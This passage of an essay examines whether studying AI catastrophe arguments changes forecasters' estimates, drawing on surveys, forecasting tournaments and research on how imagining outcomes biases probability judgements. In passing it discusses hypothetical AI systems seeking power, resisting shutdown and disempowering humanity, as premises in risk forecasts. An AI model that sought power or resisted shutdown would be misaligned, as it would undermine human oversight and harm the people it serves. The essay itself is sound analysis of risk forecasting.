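They also rated nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". People who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed with this less, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40, so the true link could be moderate or close to zero. Field overstates this in the conclusion by describing unfamiliarity as strongly correlated with low concern.

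Some of the other differences look larger. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. The results also show that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it.

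Knowing these terms is only a rough sign that someone has engaged with the arguments. About half the participants agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means, although most of them hardly knew the term. Someone could also know all four safety terms and be unable to state one good objection to the arguments that use them.

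A few safety researchers, about ten at most, may account for much of the correlation. Field recruited most of them through the fellowship. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that familiarity with instrumental convergence is scored from 0 to 4, that the safety researchers averaged 3.5 and everyone else 1.1, and that the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.3. Even if knowing the concept made no difference to concern within either group, the correlation across the sample would be roughly −0.2, which is most of the correlation Field found. The familiarity figures are invented, but anyone with the data could test the idea by leaving out the safety researchers. People who joined a safety fellowship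 are also the most likely to have been concerned before they did the reading.

### Field's reading experiment

Field's survey also included an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. One was an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises the worry about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Everyone rated the nine statements before and after reading.

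Participants' concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the increase. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the news article drew similar responses. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, although it didn't clearly change their views more than the others.

The experiment was too small to confirm Field's suggestion that people hold firm worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a comparison of two texts would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and would usually miss anything much smaller. Participants also read only a few hundred words, which Field told them would take less than five minutes, so the experiment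 can't show what happens when a sceptic works through the detailed arguments and the replies to them.

### How to separate learning from selection

Field infers from the correlations that some sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. That may be true, but a survey taken at one time can't show it.

If researchers surveyed the 1,000 people in the worked example, they would find 50 believers among the 68 who had studied the argument and 50 among the 932 who had not. A persuasive argument could produce the same figures. Perhaps only 54 of the 1,000 believed it at first, and 68 people, including four of those believers, studied it for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If studying it persuaded 46 of the other 64, researchers would again find 50 believers in each group.

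Researchers would have to ask the same people what they believed before they studied the argument to tell the two cases apart. Fifty of the 68 already believed its conclusion in the case where the argument is worthless, compared with only four in the case where it is persuasive.

Before-and-after surveys can also mislead, because news can change everyone's mind at once, as the release of ChatGPT changed how researchers saw AI progress. People who decide to read about AI risk may already have been growing more worried. FRI's 2023 project paid sceptics to engage with the arguments and followed the same people over time, but it did not choose at random who would study.

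Researchers can't force forecasters to study the arguments, but they can offer to pay a randomly chosen group to do so. Suppose they make this offer to a random half of a large group, and it raises the share who study from 7% to 57%. The average forecast of catastrophe is then 4% among people who got the offer and 3% among the rest. If the offer affects forecasts only by getting people to study, the one-percentage-point difference comes from the half of its recipients who studied because of it. Studying therefore raised those people's forecasts by about two percentage points on average.

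The researchers would have to count everyone who received the offer, including people who turned it down. If they counted only those who accepted, they would again be comparing people who chose to study with people who did not.

A trial like this would show whether studying the arguments changes forecasts, but not whether it makes them more accurate. People might become more worried just because they had spent 20 hours imagining a disaster. To check for that, the researchers could give some participants an equally detailed account of how AI development goes well.

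## What studying a detailed scenario does to a probability estimate

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining or explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who learn nothing new about it. If this happens to people who study AI risk, it may explain part of the gap between their estimates and those of superforecasters.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

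Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a higher chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better season record. In both experiments, some students also explained the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

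*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 study in which Ross and colleagues asked participants to read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it was more likely to happen.

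Hirt and Markman ran a similar study with 307 students, who read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the data showed no link between taking risks and being good at the job. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated the correlation at 0.65 on average, and those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −0.17.

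Students who explained nothing estimated it at 0.32, which didn't match the data either. So a forecaster who has never read about an AI catastrophe doesn't necessarily start out neutral. People imagine ordinary futures whenever they plan a career or save for a pension, and this may make those futures seem more certain than they are.

Carroll thought that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it, a habit called the availability heuristic. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of these experiments, instead proposes that people who explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. They give less thought to how well other outcomes would account for it.

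If Koehler is right, careful readers are at risk too, because it is hard to follow a long argument for an AI catastrophe without supposing for a while that its conclusion is true.

### Splitting an event into parts

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes said 58% on average. When students estimated the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Splitting an event into parts like this, called unpacking, tends to raise the total probability people assign to it.

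In Tversky and Koehler's theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a degree of support, s, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

People can give death from "natural causes" a lower probability than the total they give to death from "heart disease", "cancer" and "other natural causes", because the longer list reminds them of causes they would otherwise forget.

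The true share of natural deaths was about 92%, so unpacking made the students' estimate more accurate. But it also raised their estimate for unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, from 32% to 53%, when the true share was about 8%. So we can't tell whether an estimate is too high just from knowing that unpacking raised it.

Forecasters who read a report listing many ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably give higher estimates than those who answer a single question about "AI catastrophe". Those who answer the single question may forget some of the ways, while those who read the list may give too much probability to each one.

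### The conjunction fallacy

Scenarios also add details, and each one either lowers the probability of the whole story or leaves it unchanged, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Thinking they can is called the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

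At least one of these averages must be wrong, but it isn't obvious which. Perhaps the mention of Poland made an unlikely story feel convincing. Or perhaps it reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low.

An AI scenario that specifies dates, companies and a sequence of events is much less likely to come true than the general danger it illustrates, so readers who give the scenario a 20% chance should give the general danger at least 20%. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the general danger because one detail of the scenario seems far-fetched.

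### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reported the results of scenario exercises he ran with political experts. One exercise asked whether Canada would break up. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock split this question into many detailed possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 for the simple question and to 1.58 on average for the detailed possibilities.

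Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and are usually more accurate. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. Caplan, writing about the book for Econlib (2006), says that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. He quotes Tetlock's explanation that, as the stories become more specific, it gets "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

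An expert could make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by their sum, but this doesn't necessarily restore the original forecast. As an invented example, suppose an expert first gives a break-up a 20% chance. After the exercise, the break-up scenarios add up to 70% and the scenarios in which Canada survives add up to 88%. Dividing 70 by the total of 158 gives a break-up a 44% chance, more than double the original forecast. Collins reports that although the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level.

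According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the hedgehogs did no worse after the exercises because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) report in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have turned out differently. Doing no worse after the exercises isn't a reason to trust hedgehogs more, because someone who ignores every unfamiliar scenario will avoid false alarms but also miss real ones.

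Tetlock's accuracy results rest on only a few questions. The exercises made forecasts worse because they raised the probabilities of things that didn't happen. But Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995. If they had voted the other way and Canada had broken up, the experts who raised their estimates might have looked wise. Their probabilities would still have been incoherent, because the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

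Forecasters can learn to watch for this. The Good Judgment Project trained its participants for less than an hour a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins says in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training taught participants to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. He says there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and describes the project's training as a rare exception.

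### More information, more confidence

Studying a case can also make people more confident in their judgement without making it much more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right on average.

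After the first instalment, participants answered 26% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 33%. After the last instalment, their accuracy had risen only to 28%, but their confidence had risen to 53%.

Oskamp's result shows that confidence can rise much faster than accuracy. It doesn't show that information is useless in general, because the case history may not have contained much that could help with the questions. An analyst who gives forecasters more weight because they have read a lot and sound sure may be rewarding confidence they haven't earned. Hours spent on AI risk are a poor substitute for evidence that those hours improved someone's forecasts.

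### Explaining a different outcome

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier studies in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were absolutely certain. In their own experiments, people's confidence became more realistic when they listed a reason against the answer they had chosen, but not when they listed only a reason in favour.

Hirt and Markman found that explaining a different outcome can have a similar effect. In May and June 1993, they recruited 115 baseball fans and gave them information about the seven teams in the Montreal Expos' division. Some fans explained how the Expos might finish first. Others explained that and then explained how another team might finish first. All of them then estimated the Expos' chances.

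| What the fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos winning | 69% |
| The Expos, then the Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Marlins | 64% |

Explaining why a second team might win largely or completely removed the effect, except when that team was the Florida Marlins. The Marlins were in their first season, and almost nobody thought they could win. By the same logic, a forecaster who has read a detailed catastrophe scenario should also study a plausible account of how AI development goes well. A weak account written by someone who doesn't believe it might not help.

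The 46% estimate from fans who explained nothing was probably also too high. On average, they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they thought the Phillies had at least as good a chance, the two teams would together have at least a 92% chance, leaving at most 8% for the other five teams.

Fans who knew more about baseball tended to be less affected by explaining an Expos victory. This seems to conflict with Tetlock's exercises, in which the foxes who knew a subject best were the most affected. But the fans explained only one or two outcomes, while Tetlock's experts considered many detailed scenarios. Knowledge may help people resist a single story but also make it easier for them to believe many.

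The jump from 46% to 69% multiplied the odds of an Expos victory by about 2.6. If reading about an AI catastrophe had the same effect on the superforecasters in the XPT, their median would rise from 0.38% to about 1%. The AI experts' median was 3%, so an effect of this size couldn't explain the whole gap. But nobody knows whether the same factor applies to such small probabilities, or whether years of study have a larger effect than one short writing task.

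The order in which people read the two sides might matter. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier firefighter study in which a second explanation reduced the bias, but people still favoured whichever relationship they had explained first. Hirt and Markman found no such preference. Litchfield and Fan also found that people with several good explanations may feel less need for more data. Studying both sides can correct a forecaster's one-sided impression but still leave them too satisfied with what they know.

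### When many steps make a danger look too small

A long list of ways for something to happen can lead forecasters to overestimate its probability. They can also underestimate it when they consider a long list of steps that must all happen, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Suppose six things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have already happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 95% per step, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Few people can reliably tell an 80% chance from a 95% chance on questions like these, and many are reluctant to go above 90% for anything uncertain. Forecasters who are cautious at each step can therefore end up very confident in their final answer. Carlsmith's report also multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

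One of Yudkowsky's examples was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each stage produced an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, but the calculation didn't account for the strength a candidate shows by surviving the first stage, which should raise his chances at later stages. If surviving the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each of the other five to 90%, his overall chance would have been 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%.

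Forecasters can also forget that an event may happen in another way. If one of the six steps isn't necessary, multiplying by its probability makes the estimate too low.

Multiplying the six probabilities still gives the right answer if every step is necessary and each probability is right. People who plan a project step by step often overestimate its chance of success because they forget to combine the risks. So a critic who accuses a sceptic of the multiple-stage fallacy should also say which step deserves a higher probability, or describe a route to catastrophe that avoids one of the steps.

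Forecasters can check for the problem by also asking what would have to happen for humanity to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose six safeguards all have to work, and each has a 95% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The chance that at least one fails is about 26%. If a forecaster gets 2% by listing the steps to catastrophe and 26% by listing the safeguards, they should find out why the estimates differ before choosing a number.

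### The survey at a Harvard talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

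The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates how much people moved. They chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded the 40–60% range as 50% and the 60–80% range as 70%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

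| How much they had heard before | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect newcomers to change their estimates more than experts whether the talk informed people or just made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The newcomers may have changed most because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken those arguments into account. But explaining an outcome also had the most effect on Hirt and Markman's less knowledgeable participants, who learned nothing from doing so.

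The ten experts are weak evidence. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Their expertise was also self-reported.

Newcomers' confidence rose too, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. People whose risk estimates went up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. That may be true, but feeling more confident doesn't show that they had learned something, since Oskamp's participants also became much more confident while their accuracy hardly improved.

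The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50% before it began. There was no control group that heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the case for danger, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so the change may not have lasted.

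Even so, the survey is evidence that an hour of talk and discussion can accompany a noticeable rise in people's estimates. Field's short readings produced only a slight rise. We can't tell from either study whether the new estimates were more accurate.

### What useful engagement looks like

Studying the arguments should count for more when a forecaster has studied the best case on both sides and can explain in detail how the future might go badly and how it might go well. People who have read only catastrophe scenarios may know more than people who have read nothing, but their forecasts may be higher just because they have spent so long imagining disaster. Sceptics who have read only accounts of how AI will bring prosperity have the same problem in reverse.

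Forecasters should list the main possible outcomes, including some that neither side emphasises, and make sure the probabilities add up to 100%. They can write down an estimate before reading and record each change with the reason. If someone moves from 1% to 5% because an experiment showed that AI systems resist shutdown, other people can check the experiment. If the only reason is that a catastrophe now feels more real, the change deserves little weight.

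An analyst could ask half of a group to study the case for catastrophe first and the other half to start with the case against it. If the two halves still disagree after reading both, the order has affected at least some of their forecasts, because everyone has seen the same evidence. If they agree, the reading may still have misled them all in the same direction, so the analyst would also need questions that resolve soon to check whether the reading made them more accurate.

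## What happened when sceptical forecasters studied the arguments

If superforecasters give an AI catastrophe a low probability because they haven't studied the case for it, their estimates should rise once they do. Three projects roughly test this. In 2022 FRI's XPT had superforecasters and experts debate for months. In 2022 and 2023 Good Judgment had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. In April and May 2023 FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to identify or reduce their disagreement.

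These forecasts are now more than three years old. XPT participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other two projects ended in May 2023. Some forecasters may have changed their minds since.

### Four months of discussion in the XPT

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

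FRI gave participants reasons to take this seriously. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better the closer they came. It also offered prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone with a strong argument for or against alarm could earn money by sharing it.

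The median estimates for AI were still far apart at the end.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The right-hand column covers only the AI experts among the 89 experts. FRI also published median extinction forecasts of 0.225% from 78 superforecasters and 2% from 21 AI experts, but these come from a survey after the tournament.

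That survey asked people to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour, or would change the world just as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and the AI experts' to 6%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. McCluskey, the superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. The survey suggests that his guess is too high, unless he meant systems that can do much more than replace human workers.

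*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

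This explanation applies equally to the sceptics. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.01% chance by 2100 runs no more risk of embarrassment than an expert who gives it 30%. Someone can also consistently expect few dramatic changes by 2030 and great danger by 2100, so the pattern among the believers isn't proof of bias.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Perhaps some people are more inclined to expect disaster, or perhaps they had read about all of these dangers in the same places. The effective altruism movement has supported much of the work on extinction risks, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups gave similar forecasts where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports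 that they disagreed about events that had never happened before.

### Did anybody really argue?

Critics doubted that the XPT had tested engagement with the arguments at all. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough to absorb them.

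Several participants had similar complaints. McCluskey thought the discussion was useful for a couple of weeks and then dragged on for most of three months. The organisers wanted each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions, but he would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

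McCluskey did have one success, with someone in the tournament who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes and effects. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. It seems to have been rare for a specific objection to get a specific answer.

Other participants reported worse experiences. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought an existential catastrophe was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another saw someone forecast that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Sceptics also complained, and one thought most of the worried people had only a superficial grasp of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views.

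These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to write about their experience, and others thought the later discussions were good. But the accounts make it hard to treat the XPT as a test of what happens when superforecasters study the case for alarm. The XPT is better evidence that prizes and access to experts don't by themselves get people to study that case.

The teams' written summaries covered the arguments. Those who doubted extinction relied heavily on how hard it would be to kill all but 5,000 people, the XPT's threshold for extinction. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Other passages described engineered diseases and self-replicating machines. One or two people may have written each summary, so the summaries don't show how many team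 members had thought about the arguments.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors is a serious argument that extinction is unlikely, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters also gave a much lower chance than AI experts did that a tenth of humanity would die.

Reading about the subject also exposed participants to other people's estimates. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought others had been reluctant to go above the 10% given by the philosopher Toby Ord. When FRI changed the wording and examples in its question about extinction, the median estimate from members of the public fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts are presumably harder to sway, but some of their agreement may come from having seen the same figures.

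### Carlsmith's six premises

The Good Judgment project is a better test in one respect, because its reviewers assessed a particular argument. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and employed Carlsmith, paid for the project.

Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He breaks the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The superforecasters' column gives their median estimates from May 2023.

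| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
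| This goes on until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought dangerous systems were more likely to be possible, that people would have stronger reasons to build them, and that it would be harder to make them safe. Multiplying the first three rows gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters.

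All of the difference comes from the last three premises. Their product is 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 49 to 1. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith about that premise and kept their other medians, the product of all six would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%.

These superforecasters found it more plausible than Carlsmith did that AI would be hard to make safe, which is the most specialised part of the case. This counts against the idea that superforecasters give low estimates because they don't know why AI might be hard to control. They disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen after systems started to misbehave, which depends on how governments, companies and armies react. Superforecasters may well know more about that than AI researchers do.

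A critic could answer that the superforecasters accepted the third premise without seeing what follows from it. If AI systems already seek power and have done a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody knows how to fix them, a 5% chance of losing control for good looks low. We can't tell from the medians whether the superforecasters had thought this through. We would need to know which defence they expected to work, and why, against a system more capable than its opponents.

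The sixth premise is partly a question of values. Two people can expect the same future and disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for humanity to lose power permanently. Carlsmith therefore thought the superforecasters' 40% was a poor reason to change his mind. If they had accepted his 95% for that premise and kept their other medians, their product would have more than doubled, without any change in what they expected to happen.

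### How the reviewers reached 1%

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. These figures can differ even if no forecaster made a mistake. For example, one forecaster might give two premises 10% and 90%, a second might give them 90% and 10%, and a third might give both 10%. Their overall estimates would be 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each premise would be 10%, and those medians multiply to only 1%.

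The reviewers may also have adjusted their overall answers. To check for the multiple-stage fallacy, Good Judgment had asked them whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a different result from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly.

On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the two answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. This figure is higher than 1% partly because it covers another 130 years.

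The May medians may include forecasts from people who had not written a review. The reviewers first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. Some of them may have read Carlsmith's whole report, and others may have read only the questions.

The reviews were uneven. In Good Judgment's original data, one reviewer without AI expertise had a forecast of 0.01% for several questions. When Carlsmith read the review, he thought the reviewer had written no answer to one of them, "well below" 0.5% for another, and either less than 0.5% or 5% for a third. These differences matter because the dispute is about the size of small probabilities. Another reviewer, an AI expert, gave two forecasts because Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" could mean two different things, and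 Carlsmith averaged them. To notice that ambiguity, the reviewer had probably read the report carefully.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence slightly after the project. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and without persuasive arguments he wasn't sure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if high forecasts from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low ones should make him a little less worried.

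He also thought that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, not about which considerations existed. If so, successful forecasters' greatest advantage may be in weighing considerations, a skill that hardly shows in what they write. A superforecaster's forecast could therefore contain something new even if their review doesn't. But this defence is hard to check, and an AI expert could make the same claim about their own intuition.

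### Eighty hours with the other side

FRI designed the 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to answer the complaints about the XPT. It recruited sceptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. It started its search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded this project, and looked for researchers, in AI safety and elsewhere, who knew the subject and could explain their worries clearly.

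The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, about why this might be the most important century in history. Most of them attended three question sessions with specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and the participants kept arguing on an online forum between calls.

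Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell. Five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs. One more raised a forecast, but only to correct a typing error. Measured in log-odds, the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting median, and the concerned group's median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics'.

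More of the movement in forecasts was towards the sceptics' view. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of this can be credited to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to AI taking control without causing one, and the sixth gave no reason.

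Small changes in belief may be normal when people who disagree work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run experiments to help settle their dispute, while FRI's participants could only argue and make forecasts about an event up to 77 years away.

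The 80 hours included writing forecasts and explanations on many narrower questions, such as the future price of computing power, so not all of that time went into the case for catastrophe. FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, but many of them already worked on AI risk. Eighty hours is a lot for a forecaster to spend on one subject, but it is much less than the years some of the concerned participants had spent on it.

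### Could the groups state each other's case?

FRI's researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The participants might not have understood each other's arguments, they might expect different things to happen by 2030, they might expect different things in the long run, or they might have deeper differences in how they see the world.

To check the first, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants reproduced most of the sceptics' case. They wrote that extinction would require many unprecedented events, that killing everyone is very hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would probably notice and deal with problems in time. They said less about the sceptics' arguments that there is little evidence AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people and that 2100 is too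 soon for systems that dangerous.

The sceptics did about as well. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of making AI safe, the pressure on companies to be careless, and the lack of good base rates for something unprecedented. They also described instrumental convergence. One sceptic, stating the other side's case, wrote that his own team had given no convincing reason to dismiss that case.

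The sceptics' summaries of the concerned view left out the argument that humanity survives only if many things all go right. This reverses the sceptics' own favourite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Someone who had fully absorbed the concerned view might be expected to mention it. But the researchers quote only one concerned participant making the point, in three words, so it may not have come up much in the discussions.

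The researchers judged the summaries themselves and knew which group had written them, so this was an easier test than Caplan's ideological Turing test. Participants were also less sure than the researchers that everyone had understood. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the other group's understanding and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or the facts.

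Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against the idea that a lack of engagement explains the gap, though they allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. That seems about right. The sceptics had met the main arguments and could repeat them, so it isn't fair to say they gave low estimates because they had never heard the case. A critic can still say that they hadn't understood it properly, but should then name something they got wrong. Otherwise the critic could dismiss any amount of study as too little whenever it ended in disagreement.

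### Why these sceptics may not be typical

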